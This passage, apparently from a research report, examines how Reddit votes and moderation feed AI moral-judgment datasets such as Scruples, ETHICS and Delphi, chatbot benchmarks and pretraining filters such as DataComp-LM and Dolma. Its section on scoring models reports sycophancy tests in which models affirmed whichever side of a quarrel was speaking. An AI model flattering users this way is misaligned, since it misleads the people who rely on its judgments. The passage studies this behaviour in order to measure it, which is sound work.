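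The 798 respondents mostly supported the rules. On a scale from 1 to 5, average support was between 4.1 and 4.5 for four of the five rules, and 3.5 for the ban on accusing others of arguing in bad faith. Each respondent then saw five real reported comments, and said what they would do as a moderator and what they thought the actual moderators had done.

Members' opinions matched moderators' actions poorly. The correlation ranged from 0.15 to 0.45 depending on the rule, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It was lowest for the rule that direct replies must challenge the original poster's view. Respondents predicted that moderators would remove 39% of the comments reported under this rule, but moderators had removed 80%. Respondents themselves wanted to remove slightly fewer comments than they predicted moderators would.

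High overall approval of moderators, as in the r/AskHistorians census, is therefore weak evidence that members would endorse each label. Even when respondents reread the comments with the rules in front of them, they found violations of most rules about as often as moderators did, but not reliably in the same comments.

Some of this disagreement reflects inconsistency among moderators rather than a divide between moderators and members. Four of the 19 moderators judged 134 comments without knowing the original decisions and disagreed with those decisions 26% of the time, compared with 30% for members who judged the same comments. The sample is small, but it suggests that an auditor should measure how often moderators disagree with one another before attributing the mismatch to moderators' norms. Reported comments are harder to judge than most, so agreement across the whole subreddit is probably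 higher.

In at least one case, moderators deliberately overruled members. A moderator told the researchers that the moderators had adopted the rule against accusations of bad faith precisely because so many users didn't consider such accusations rude. Removals under that rule reflect what the moderators wanted the community to become, so a developer who took them as evidence of the members' norms would wrongly conclude that members considered these accusations rude.

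Who answers such a survey also affects the result. Members supported the rules more strongly if they commented more often, and less strongly if moderators had removed more of their comments. Respondents had written a median of 4 comments in the subreddit over the previous month, compared with 9 among everyone invited. Koshy and colleagues weighted the responses to correct for such differences, and their findings hardly changed.

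However, the survey invitations went only to people who commented, because Reddit gives researchers no way to identify members who don't. If some members had stopped commenting because they disliked the moderators' decisions, the survey would overstate agreement, and researchers could not use weights to estimate by how much. An auditor who has a moderator's cooperation could pin an anonymous poll to the top of the subreddit, where lurkers would see it, but the poll would still miss people who had already left.

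## Comparing a community's moral verdicts with those of outsiders

The survey of r/ChangeMyView compared moderators with members of their own forum. If a model will serve the general public, an auditor also needs to know whether people outside the forum would judge as its members do. r/AmItheAsshole suits this comparison because users describe a quarrel, ask whether they were in the wrong, and receive explicit verdicts from other users. A researcher can show the same stories to outsiders and compare the answers. Several datasets for teaching or testing moral judgment also draw on this forum.

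### How a quarrel gets a verdict

Commenters choose from five labels. The last column gives each label's share of 1.26 million verdicts in *Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit* (2021), excluding INFO.

| Label | Meaning | Who is at fault | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTA | Not the Asshole | The other party | 57% |
| YTA | You're the Asshole | The poster | 30% |
| NAH | No Assholes Here | Nobody | 7% |
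| ESH | Everyone Sucks Here | Both sides | 6% |
| INFO | Not enough information | Undecided | – |

Only labels in direct replies to the post count (Chen, Shin and colleagues, *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, 2026). Other users vote on the replies, and the label in the top-scoring comment becomes the official verdict 18 hours after the post appears (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, 2025). An upvote should mean that the voter agrees with the judgment. But *Influence of the majority group on individual judgments in online spontaneous conversations* (2025) reports that about half of users take part without following the guidelines, so some upvotes may reward humor rather than express agreement. Early votes can also lift one comment above the others.

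The official verdict therefore depends on which comment gets the most votes, not on how many commenters take each side. Suppose the host from the shoe example asks the forum whether it was rude to make guests take off their shoes. Of 100 commenters, 32 answer NTA, 28 NAH, 38 YTA and 2 ESH, so 60 clear the host and 40 blame them. If the wittiest comment says YTA and gets the most votes, the official verdict is YTA. A developer who ignores the votes and takes the most common label also gets YTA. A developer who first merges the labels into "at fault" and "not at fault" gets "not at fault".

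Even this last label hides the split. In a dataset it looks the same as the label of a post on which 99 of 100 commenters cleared the poster. A model that gives the majority's answer about the shoes would score 100% on the post while disagreeing with 40 of its 100 judges. (Developers can avoid this by training a model on the whole distribution of verdicts.)

Chen and colleagues counted comments instead of votes, partly because votes accumulate for the majority or the official verdict. An auditor who receives a column headed "verdict" should ask how the verdicts were determined.

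### Into Scruples, ETHICS and Delphi

Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2021) used the forum to build Scruples, a dataset of 625,000 judgments on about 32,000 real-life dilemmas. They kept the number of commenters who chose each label and found that people were often divided. A model can therefore learn from Scruples how divided people are on a question, such as a 60–40 split on one about shoes.

Hendrycks and colleagues (2021) took posts from the same forum for part of ETHICS, a set of questions that tests whether language models can predict moral judgments. They kept a post only if it had at least 100 votes and 95% of the voters agreed. Scruples would include the shoe post and record its split vote, but ETHICS would exclude it. The filter makes the labels easier to defend, since hardly any voters disputed them, but it measures agreement only within the forum. If people who dislike the forum's morals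 stay away, 95% of those who remain could agree on something that most outsiders reject.

Other datasets used the forum's stories but not its verdicts. *Social Chemistry 101* (2020) reused the titles of 30,000 posts, such as "not wanting to do household chores". Paid workers wrote the moral rules for these titles.

Delphi, the model that predicts people's moral judgments, had a similar source. Its developers trained it on about 1.7 million judgments from several datasets, including Social Chemistry 101, Scruples and part of ETHICS. From Scruples they took pairs of actions in which paid workers had picked the less ethical one. Delphi learned mostly from what crowd workers thought about situations that Reddit users had posted, so an auditor who surveyed Reddit's voters would be studying the wrong people. Reddit users still influenced Delphi because their posts determined which situations the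 workers judged.

In *A Word on Machine Ethics*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) objected that Delphi turned a description of what annotators thought into a ruling on what is right, and that averaging many people's views hides their disagreement. They also asked who could be held accountable for such a model's bad judgments. Delphi's developers replied that Delphi was a research prototype that described the views of US crowd workers, and that nobody should take its answers as advice. They added that AI systems already make choices with moral consequences, so leaving moral judgment out of them would not be neutral.

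Their later account, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025), presents Delphi as a system that predicts the moral judgments of US participants. They report that it handled new situations better than off-the-shelf language models, but had limited cultural awareness and pervasive biases. They suggest combining such predictions with explicit moral principles, an idea they trace to the philosopher John Rawls.

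This narrower description addresses part of the criticism, because an auditor can check a prediction about US participants by asking some of them. It doesn't help a user who types in a question and reads "it's wrong" without being told who thinks so.

### Similar dilemmas in the wider population

*A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas* (Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues, 2025) contains the best-known comparison between the forum and the American public. The study began with 369,161 posts and 11 million comments. Human coders spent over 1,300 hours developing a list of 29 types of dilemma, such as broken promises, rudeness and telling someone else's secret. A model trained on 5,090 hand-labelled posts then sorted the remaining posts into these types.

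For each type, the researchers calculated how often commenters blamed the poster. The average across posts was 31%. Cheating drew the most blame, at 45%, followed by lying, at 43%. Commenters were least likely to blame posters who had failed to do something that a friend, partner or relative wanted, blaming 24% of them.

Next, 510 Americans, a sample stratified to match the census, each described an experience that had made them worry about being in the wrong. A separate group judged how wrong the writers had been. The researchers sorted these new stories into the same 29 types. The types that were common on the forum were mostly common in the new stories too (correlation 0.73), and the types that commenters blamed most were mostly the ones that the second group considered most wrong (correlation 0.68).

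Both comparisons are between types of dilemma. The participants judged their fellow Americans' stories, not the forum's posts, so we can't tell from the study how many of the forum's verdicts they would have reversed. The census-matched sample of 510 people supplied the stories, not the judgments, so "representative" describes the dilemmas more than the verdicts.

A correlation also does not measure differences in overall harshness. Suppose the forum blames 45% of cheats, 35% of rude people and 24% of those who let a friend down, while outsiders blame 65%, 55% and 44%. The correlation is 1, yet outsiders blame 20 more people in every hundred. Two groups can also blame the same share of cheats without blaming the same cheats. And with only 29 types, the correlation of 0.68 is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.4 to 0.8.

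The study gives good evidence that the forum's quarrels resemble those of ordinary American life. Someone who wanted realistic moral questions for an American audience could reasonably take them from the forum and ask people outside it for the answers.

### Outsiders judging the same posts

Chen and colleagues showed the forum's posts to outsiders, but they wanted to know whether people change a moral judgment after learning what others think. They chose 135 posts that had received 54,827 verdicts, and recruited 2,159 adults through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each participant read two posts. For each, they said whether the poster was at fault and how confident they were, then saw some information and answered again.

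The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group learned what percentage of commenters had agreed with them, another learned how certain the commenters on each side had sounded, and a third learned both. The control group instead picked a topic label for the post. The researchers called a judgment "weakened" if the participant switched verdicts or became less confident.

| What participants saw | Switched verdict | All weakened judgments |
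|---|---|---|
| Nothing about other people's views | 3.2% | 5.3% |
| How the forum had split | 8.9% | 15.9% |
| How certain each side sounded | 6.6% | 10.6% |
| Both | 5.2% | 12.1% |

Seeing the split tripled the rate of weakening, although participants read none of the commenters' reasons. Most of the effect was on people who were outnumbered. Of the judgments that went against the forum's majority, 27.3% weakened, compared with 7.9% of those that agreed with it. But among participants who weren't already fully confident, 25.9% became more confident after seeing the split, compared with 8.6% in the control group.

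The first answers are more useful for an audit because participants gave them before seeing anything about the forum's views. These answers matched the forum's majority in 633 of 1,072 cases in the group that later saw the split, and in 608 of 1,084 cases in the group that later saw both kinds of information. The combined rate is 58%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

The 58% figure is low partly because Chen and colleagues deliberately picked divisive posts. In 105 of the 135 posts, at least 30% of the commenters had sided with the minority. The minority averaged 34% across all the posts, so a commenter picked at random would have matched the majority only 66% of the time. Outsiders matched it about 8 percentage points less often than that, and with more than 2,000 answers the gap is unlikely to be chance.

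Factors other than who judged the posts may explain part of the gap. The posts date from before May 2020, and the researchers preregistered the experiment in July 2025, so opinions may have changed in between. Commenters could also read earlier verdicts before writing their own. If a displayed tally sways people on the forum as it did in the experiment, some commenters joined a majority they would have opposed had they judged alone, and 66% is too high a standard.

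The outsiders also weren't a representative sample of any public. About 39% lived in the United States, 24% in South Africa and 12% in the United Kingdom. All spoke fluent English, and the entry requirements didn't exclude Reddit users. Agreement would probably be higher on the many posts where the forum is nearly unanimous, so the 58% figure can't be generalized to the whole forum. But it is a reason for caution about treating the majority verdict on a divisive post as what people in general think.

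### Men, women and the people who judge them

An auditor may also check whether the forum judges some groups more harshly than others. *Modeling the boundaries of social norms online* (De Candia, 2021) extracted posters' age and gender from notes such as "24F" and found harsher verdicts on men and on some age groups. According to Chen and colleagues, a later paper by De Candia and colleagues (2022) reported that male and older posters receive more negative verdicts.

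The extraction also introduces errors. In *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy* (Hou, Daumé and Rudinger, 2026), this kind of pattern matching sometimes labeled the writer of "I'm 24" as a 24-year-old male. Such mistakes count some women as men, which would tend to shrink a gender gap, so they are unlikely to have created the gap.

In *Moral Judgments in Online Discourse are not Biased by Gender*, Betti, Bajardi and De Francisci Morales (2024) found the same gap in 33,421 posts. The odds of a negative verdict were 2.2 times as high for men as for women, which means roughly 31% of men's posts received one, compared with 17% of women's. They then asked whether commenters were prejudiced against men or whether men posted stories in which they had behaved worse.

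To separate these explanations, Betti and colleagues paired posts by men with posts by women that told similar stories. They used a language model to turn each post into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then matched posts whose numbers were close. The two posters also had to be within five years of each other in age and write about the same general topic. If commenters were prejudiced, the men in these pairs should still have received more blame.

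In the 699 pairs that met a fairly loose standard of similarity, men were 6 percentage points more likely to receive a negative verdict. But people who read a sample of 100 pairs judged 28 of them to be dissimilar. The difference was 30 points among those 28 pairs, but only 3 points among the pairs they considered similar, which chance could explain. The researchers concluded that the stories, and not the posters' gender, account for most of the gap. In posts about friendship and relationships, however, men fared somewhat worse even after matching.

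The paper's title overstates what this evidence shows. With so few truly similar pairs, the 95% confidence interval around the 3-point difference runs from −10 to +16, so commenters could be noticeably harsher on men, or somewhat kinder, without the study detecting it. The 699 pairs involve only 6% of the posts by men, so the result provides little evidence about stories that one gender seldom tells.

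Hou and colleagues asked whether commenters' gender and age affect their verdicts. They identified commenters who had stated both in a post of their own, and analysed 126,716 of their verdicts on posters who had done the same. They controlled for the topic, length and score of the post, and for how lenient each commenter tended to be. Commenters were 3.2 percentage points more likely to clear a poster of their own gender. This gap rose to 5.4 points when the poster's quarrel was with someone of the other gender, and disappeared when both parties were of the same gender.

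Age had a smaller effect. A 20-year-old was about 1 point more likely to clear another 20-year-old than to clear a 30-year-old, and older commenters showed less of this favouritism.

This can be consistent with the finding that gender doesn't bias verdicts, because favouritism by individual judges affects the overall verdict only if one gender supplies more of the judges. In Hou and colleagues' data, women wrote 82% of the verdicts on women's posts and 80% of those on men's. Women therefore received 82% of their verdicts from their own gender, compared with 20% for men. Multiplying this 62-point difference by the 3.2-point favouritism gives women an advantage of about 2 points for the same story.

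Betti and colleagues could not have detected an advantage of 2 points, so the two studies are compatible. Favouritism of this size cannot explain a raw gap of 14 points between men and women. Most of that gap probably comes from differences in the stories men and women tell, as Betti and colleagues argue, although neither study can rule out a further modest bias. An advantage of 2 points would reverse the majority only on posts that divide the forum almost evenly.

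Most of Reddit's American users are men, yet women wrote four-fifths of these verdicts. The figure covers only people who had disclosed their gender, which women may do more often on this forum, but it shows how badly a site-wide survey could mislead an auditor about one subreddit. Researchers could extract only gender and age, but *Unifying Data Perspectivism and Personalization* (2022) notes De Candia's finding that the other subreddits a commenter has posted in also help to predict their verdicts. A change in the forum's audience could therefore alter its morals even if the balance of men and women stayed the same.

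### Scoring models against the forum

Researchers now use the forum's verdicts to test chatbots. Sachdeva and van Nuenen gave seven models 10,826 posts from late 2022 and early 2023, and compared the models' answers with the label in each top comment. The models often disagreed with one another, but their combined verdict came close to the Redditors' consensus. All seven models are now old, so their individual scores no longer matter much. But researchers running newer tests still have to decide what it means when a model disagrees with the forum.

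In one of the posts, a woman refused to go into a shop to buy emergency contraception for her 18-year-old sister, who has social anxiety. The top comment called this "dangerously stupid" and blamed her. Three of the models also rated her at fault, including one that rated the sister at fault too, and four rated her not at fault. Those four were wrong by the forum's standard, but nobody surveyed the public about this post. On divisive posts, the outsiders in Chen and colleagues' study disagreed with the forum majority 42% of the time. A model that matched the forum on 90% of such posts would rank first in a test of this kind, but it would match the forum much more closely than it matched those outsiders.

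Mismatches are especially hard to interpret in tests of sycophancy, the tendency of a chatbot to tell users what they want to hear. Suppose the forum blames 100 posters and a chatbot clears 42 of them. If most members of the public would also clear 30 of those 42, at most 12 of the chatbot's answers are more lenient than the public's, even though all 42 look like flattery when compared with the forum's verdicts.

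Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, found that 12 of 13 models were more lenient than the forum. The community had blamed the poster in 53.6% of their 847 posts, and the models did so in 39.6% on average. The size of such a gap depends on which posts the researchers select. If *B* is the share of posters whom the forum blamed, *c* the share of those whom the model clears, and *b* the share of cleared posters whom the model blames, then the model's rate of blame minus the forum's is

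*b*(1 − *B*) − *cB*

Suppose a hypothetical model clears 35% of the posters the forum blamed and blames 10% of those it cleared. If the forum blamed 53.6% of posters (*B*), as in Li and colleagues' sample, the model would look about 14 points too lenient, close to the average they found. If *B* were 22%, as in Betti and colleagues' posts, the same model would blame almost exactly as many people as the forum did. An auditor should therefore ask for *b* and *c* separately, since the overall rate can hide both kinds of disagreement or exaggerate one of them.

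Researchers can also test for sycophancy without assuming that the forum is right. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) cites a test by Cheng and colleagues that presented the same quarrel from opposing points of view. In nearly half the cases, models affirmed whichever side was speaking. The test needs no human verdict, because a model that sides with both parties against each other contradicts itself. The results need careful interpretation only when nobody did anything wrong, since clearing both sides is then consistent.

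A model's verdict can also change with how a researcher asks for it. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva rewrote 2,939 posts from early 2025 without changing the underlying quarrel. Trivial edits, such as a different location, changed 7.5% of four models' verdicts, which is within the range of how often the models contradicted themselves anyway. Retelling the story in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's jargon, changed 24.3%. The models may partly be recognising a typical r/AmItheAsshole post and answering as the forum's commenters would, although the experiment can't establish this.

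The instructions mattered even more. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva varied whether a model gave its verdict before or after its explanation, and where the instructions appeared in the prompt. Different versions produced the same verdict only 67.6% of the time. A difference of a few points between two models' scores could therefore come from the prompt. Anyone who reports such scores should at least repeat the test with several wordings, and separate the results for divisive posts from those for posts on which nearly all commenters agreed.

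### What comparisons across languages add

All these verdicts are in English, and most of the evidence about outsiders comes from English speakers. Li and colleagues partly extend the comparison beyond English. In addition to their 847 Reddit posts, they adapted 1,048 dilemmas from a Chinese collection, and they translated each set into the other language. They then instructed nine of the models to reason in English or in Chinese, regardless of the story's language. This separates the effect of reading a story in Chinese from that of reasoning about it in Chinese.

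In one story, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend, a recovering addict, unless she takes a paternity test. One model condemned the parents when it worked in English and supported them when it worked in Chinese. Across the nine models, switching the reasoning language changed the rate of blame by 7.2 percentage points on average, and switching the story language changed it by 3.5. Part of the difference may come from the instructions, which told a model to think like a native Chinese speaker and could have prompted it to act out a stereotype.

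A model that agrees with the forum in English may therefore judge by different standards when a user writes to it in Chinese, and an audit in one language doesn't cover the other. But the results don't show what Chinese people think of the Reddit posts, because none judged them. The human answers to the Chinese dilemmas also came from a different procedure. The original collection marked the right choice in multiple-choice questions, and Li and colleagues converted these into stories with a verdict of guilty or not guilty. Models are more lenient than both sets of answers, but that doesn't show that the two publics agree.

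### Running the missing comparison

Nobody in these studies asked a representative sample of a stated population to judge a random selection of the forum's posts. An auditor could do so with three groups of judges. The first is the original commenters. The second consists of forum members who see only the post, with no comments, scores or official verdict. The third is a sample of the reference population, who see the same text under the same conditions. If *f*, *g* and *p* are the shares of each group who clear the poster, then

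*f* − *p* = (*f* − *g*) + (*g* − *p*)

The first bracket covers what happens on the forum, such as people following earlier verdicts or commenting only when they feel strongly. The second is the difference between members and the public. Suppose 60% of commenters clear the host in the shoe dispute, compared with 54% of members who judge alone and 45% of the public. Of the 15-point gap between commenters and the public, 6 points come from the forum's process and 9 from its membership. If the auditor had compared only these two groups, all 15 points would have looked like a difference in morals.

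With 100 judges in each group, chance will typically move a single share by about 5 points, so the auditor should average over many posts and put little weight on any one. It would also help to ask half of each group whether the poster is "the asshole" and the other half whether the poster did something morally wrong, because Yudkin and colleagues acknowledge that the first wording may lead people to judge the poster's character rather than the act. The same design works for a verdict forum on any platform and in any language, if the researchers can obtain the original stories and find members who haven't already read the replies.

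## How votes select the text that models are pretrained on

Verdicts from r/AmItheAsshole end up in datasets about morality, where an auditor would know to look for them. Votes also affect models much earlier, when developers use them to choose web pages for pretraining.

### From upvoted links to pages that resemble them

In 2019 OpenAI built WebText, the training data for its model GPT-2, from pages linked in Reddit posts that had a score of at least three. Reddit gives every post one upvote from its own author, so upvotes from two other users were enough to include a page. A threshold that low mostly filters out links that nobody noticed.

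*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) examined OpenWebText, a public replica of WebText, because the original isn't available. 1% of its 311,000 web domains supplied 75% of the documents. The BBC and the *Guardian* supplied the most, at 1.5% each, and the links tended to come from busy subreddits such as r/politics and r/worldnews. Reddit's voters therefore passed on the norms of British and American newsrooms along with their own preferences. An auditor who knew only who votes on Reddit would overlook the people who wrote the articles.

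For GPT-3, in 2020, OpenAI used Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. It trained a classifier to distinguish a random sample of these pages from sources it trusted: Wikipedia, books and pages chosen through Reddit links. The classifier then scored each page in the archive by how closely it resembled the trusted sources, and pages with higher scores were more likely to enter the training data. Pages no longer needed upvotes to be included, but resembling upvoted pages improved their odds.

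*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) compares ways of choosing pretraining data. It uses upvoted answers, rather than upvoted links, as examples of good writing. Its classifier learns partly from r/explainlikeimfive, a subreddit where people ask for simple explanations of complicated subjects.

### How one subreddit's answers score the web

The classifier's positive examples are high-scoring posts from r/explainlikeimfive, mixed with OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers written mostly by language models. Its negative examples are pages from RefinedWeb, a cleaned-up selection from Common Crawl. These pages count as negative because they are ordinary web pages, not because anyone read them and judged them bad.

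From these examples, a program called fastText learns a weight for each word or short run of words. Positive weights point towards the good examples and negative weights towards ordinary web pages. To score a new page, the program averages the weights of everything on it. If that average is *s*, the estimated probability that the page belongs with the positive examples is

1 / (1 + *e*⁻ˢ)

Suppose two web pages recommend taking off shoes indoors. A guesthouse in Kyoto writes, "Please remove shoes at entrance. Slippers provided. No outdoor shoes on tatami." A parenting site writes, "Shoes pick up dirt and bacteria when you walk outside, so many families leave them at the door." If the average weights are −5 for the guesthouse page and −3 for the parenting page, the probabilities are about 0.7% and 4.7%, so both look far more like ordinary web pages than like the positive examples. But Li,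 Fang and colleagues kept the highest-scoring 10% of pages, whatever their probabilities. If the cut-off is 2%, a model will learn from the parenting page and not from the guesthouse page, although both recommend the same custom and no Reddit user voted on either.

The weights apply a small community's taste to text written elsewhere. Suppose a phrase appears in 6% of the subreddit's answers, 2% of the synthetic ones and 1% of ordinary web pages. If half of the positive examples come from Reddit and half are synthetic, the phrase appears in 4% of them, four times its rate on the web. It gets a positive weight and raises the score of every page that contains it, whether a medical charity or a mechanic wrote the page.

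The votes probably matter less than the choice of forum. Because the negative examples are web pages and not low-scoring answers from the same subreddit, the classifier can't learn what separates a popular answer from an unpopular one. It mostly learns what separates r/explainlikeimfive and chatbot text from everything else. An auditor could check this by training a second classifier on randomly chosen answers from the subreddit. If the two classifiers kept nearly the same pages, then who voted had little effect on which pages were selected.

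Because the labels depend only on where a text came from, the classifier can also make odd mistakes. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) examined a classifier built the same way, which gave many clear, informative texts a probability of 0%, often because they resembled pages in RefinedWeb, and gave many nonsensical texts 100%.

### What Dolma keeps from Reddit

Some developers include Reddit text in pretraining and use votes and removals to decide which of it to keep. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) published their rules in *Dolma*. The Dolma dataset contains about three trillion tokens (words and word fragments) of English text. Reddit posts and comments written between December 2005 and March 2023 supply 89 billion of these tokens, or 3%.

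The developers dropped comments with a score below three. They reasoned that low scores are more common deep inside a discussion and for content that tends to start emotionally charged exchanges. They also dropped everything that moderators had removed or that authors had deleted or marked as adult material, and excluded 26,123 subreddits that were banned or had more than 10% of their posts tagged as adult.

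A separate rule excluded comments shorter than 500 characters. The comment about taking off shoes has a score of 22, so it would easily pass the vote rule, but it is only 61 characters long. The length rule favours people who write long comments, and it presumably excludes many of the quick jokes that Reddit's voters like.

Dolma leaves out removed text, so it reflects each subreddit's local rules, such as the ban on jokes in r/AskHistorians. A model trained on Dolma is trained on fewer jokes about history, but gets no sign that anyone objected to the missing ones. A removal therefore has a weaker effect here than in a dataset that labels the comment "inappropriate". Excluding a whole subreddit is less precise. A forum about sexual health could exceed the 10% limit, and then its untagged posts would be missing too.

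Soldaini and colleagues used fixed rules instead of a classifier to judge the quality of Dolma's web pages, based on features such as repetition and punctuation. They describe the criteria behind quality filters in general as "inherently ideological". Users' approval therefore selected only the Reddit text and some of the code, where a rule dropped projects with few or no stars on GitHub, a site for sharing software. In DataComp-LM, by contrast, Reddit's votes had some influence on the choice of every web page.

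### Whose writing scores highly

Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt GPT-3's filter from OpenAI's description to find out whose writing such a filter selects. They ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high-school newspapers and used each school's location to look up census data. The table shows how much each feature of a school or its area changed the average score of its articles (from 0 to 100), with the other features held constant.

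| Difference between two schools | Difference in average score |
|---|---|
| Entirely urban county instead of entirely rural | +6.9 |
| 10 percentage points more adults with a college degree | +0.6 |
| Home values twice as high | +1.0 |
| Twice as many students | +0.6 |
| Public instead of private | +1.5 |

Each effect is modest, but they add up. For example, one public school might have 2,000 students and be in a fully urban county where 60% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $800,000. Another might have 250 students and be in a fully rural county where 15% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $100,000. Based on these effects, the first school's newspaper would score about 14 points higher than the second's.

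However, these features explain only about 14% of the variation between schools, and the comparison didn't control for subject, which can matter much more. Opinion articles entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than articles about food. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points. Some of the gap between urban and rural schools may therefore exist because rural students write about different subjects or in a more personal way.

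High scores didn't mean the writing was accurate, either. Gururangan and colleagues found no clear difference in scores between articles from factually reliable and unreliable news outlets. Among Pulitzer Prize-winning books and plays, poetry and drama scored lower than non-fiction.

This study can't show how much of the pattern comes from Reddit, because the filter's trusted sources also included books and Wikipedia. Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) tested the sources separately in *AboutMe*. They found 10.3 million websites with a page where the creators describe themselves, and extracted the creators' interests, occupations and locations. They then used ten filters to score another page from each site. One filter was a classifier trained on pages linked on Reddit and another was trained on Wikipedia, both with the same ordinary web pages as negative examples.

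The table gives the results for people in particular roles. "Kept" means that a page survived when the researchers kept only the top 10% of all pages, and "removed" means that it disappeared when they removed only the bottom 10%. A role that fared no better or worse than average would have a rate of 10% in both columns.

| Source of good examples | Kept most often | Removed most often |
|---|---|---|
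| Pages linked on Reddit | Game developers (43%), game designers (39%), data scientists (35%) | Home inspectors (31%), residential specialists (27%), realtors (26%) |
| Wikipedia | Laureates (35%), sopranos (33%), conductors (32%) | Wedding planners (21%), home inspectors (20%), people who call themselves "momma" (20%) |

A game developer's page was more than four times as likely as the average page to survive the stricter filter when Reddit's links were the standard. Classical musicians' pages did best when the standard was Wikipedia. Topic probably accounts for much of this. Lucy and colleagues found that many topics had a stronger effect on quality scores than the creator's region, or whether the creator was a person or an organisation. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower. The researchers didn't study race or gender, which few people state on such pages,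 so we can't tell from their results whether the filters treat people differently on either basis.

A strict cut-off can turn a small difference in scores into a large difference in what a model learns from. Suppose two groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, but one group's average is lower by a fifth of a standard deviation. A cut-off that admits 50% of the higher-scoring group's pages would admit 42% of the other group's. A stricter cut-off that admits 10% of the higher-scoring group's pages would admit only 6.9% of the other's, almost a third fewer. An auditor should therefore compare the share of each group's pages that passes the developer's actual cut-off, not only the groups' average scores.

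### Filters in 2025 and 2026

Votes still influence new training data, largely through DataComp-LM's classifier. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes this classifier as widely used. *GneissWeb* (2025), a dataset of web pages, uses it as one of two classifiers.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of openly documented models, describes a new classifier built the same way. Its developers again used r/explainlikeimfive and OpenHermes 2.5 as positive examples, and added conversations with chatbots. They no longer list Reddit as a separate source of text, but the classifier trained partly on the subreddit scored 9.7 billion web documents, and web pages make up 76% of the final pretraining text. The developers cite a 2019 dataset for the subreddit's answers, so a model from late 2025 depends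 on votes cast at least six years earlier.

*Olmo 3* also describes a change that should reduce the preference for certain subjects. The developers sorted web pages into 24 topics and ranked each page only against others on the same topic, so a realtor's page would no longer compete with news about video games. But the ranking can still favour one style of writing within a topic, so the guesthouse could still rank below the parenting site. The developers also planned to repeat high-scoring pages during training, so a page's score affects how often it appears in the training data as well as whether it appears.

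Votes on other sites can also be used to select training text. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the previous generation, OLMo 2, was trained on Stack Exchange text in a later stage. Its developers kept a question and answer only if the question had an accepted answer and at least three votes, and the answer had at least five votes. Votes on Stack Exchange are meant to measure usefulness, so this rule is easier to defend for selecting programming text than a Reddit score would be for judging manners.

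Other popular filters don't use votes. The classifier behind FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of web text, learned from a language model's ratings of how educational each page was. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) tested it and two similar classifiers by telling a language model to rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. The new style alone got roughly 5% to 7% of pages past filters that would have rejected the originals. Dropping votes therefore doesn't make a filter neutral, and an auditor would have to study the language model's preferences instead of the voters'.

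### Licensing and undisclosed filters

Reddit also sells access to its data. In February 2024 Reuters reported that Google would pay about $60 million a year, and OpenAI announced its own agreement that May. In the filing for its stock-market listing, Reddit reported data-licensing contracts worth $203 million in total, with terms of two to three years, so the arrangements may have changed since.

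The agreements give these companies a continuing supply of new posts in a structured form, while Dolma's copy of Reddit stops in March 2023. This supply makes it easier to filter by recent scores, but it isn't clear from the announcements whether or how votes affect either company's pretraining. A company might pay for Reddit's data mainly to answer questions about current events.

Soldaini and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the developers of GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Claude had disclosed little or nothing about their pretraining data, not even its size. OpenAI had disclosed more about GPT-3, describing its filter well enough for outsiders to rebuild it. The evidence on filters therefore comes mostly from open projects and older models, and it may not describe the models that most people use. An auditor of a closed model should ask its developer for the filter's positive and negative examples, the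 dates of any votes, and the cut-off. The developer could also run the filter on pages supplied by the auditor, which would show whose writing it rejects without disclosing the training data.

### Whether a model adopts the selected writers' norms

Gururangan et al. and Lucy et al. measured which texts filters select, but they didn't train language models on those texts, so their results can't show whether a model adopts the norms of the people who wrote them. Gururangan et al. do cite evidence that GPT-3 often produced stereotypes about minorities and that dialogue systems performed badly on minority dialects of English. They argue that one would expect this if a narrow, powerful group had written the training data. But those findings don't come from comparing otherwise identical models trained with and without the filter, so the stereotypes could also come from the web in general.

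Ma and colleagues ran a controlled comparison of models' abilities, but not of their norms. They trained small models on 60 billion tokens of web text each. The model trained on text chosen by DataComp-LM's classifier averaged 50.2% on seven tests of common sense and school science, compared with 47.7% for a model trained on randomly chosen text. A model trained on text chosen for its diversity scored 48.9% on the same tests but predicted computer code better than the other two. Filters can therefore change a model's abilities, and the higher test scores explain why developers use them.

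The effect on norms is harder to predict. A filter that favours news articles will admit some that defend a custom and others that condemn it. If a filter discarded the guesthouse's page and kept the parenting site's, the training data would still include a hygiene-based reason for taking off shoes but would have one less example of how people in Japan treat their floors, and this wouldn't turn a model against the custom.

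An auditor could test the effect by training pairs of small models that differ only in the filter's positive examples. One filter might learn from r/explainlikeimfive and the other from an English-language forum in India. Small models are poor at discussing morals, so the auditor could instead describe a host who asks guests to take off their shoes and compare how likely each model is to continue with "rude" or "polite". The auditor would also put several hundred such questions to members of both forums. If the models differed in the same direction as the members, and by more than two models trained on the same data differ from each other, the filters would probably have passed on some of the forums' norms. Later training could still strengthen or erase the difference.

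## How votes shape reward models and generated answers

Votes can influence a model again after pretraining if developers use them to train its reward model. They can also help a search tool choose which comments a chatbot reads before it answers, without changing the chatbot itself.

### How two scores become a preference

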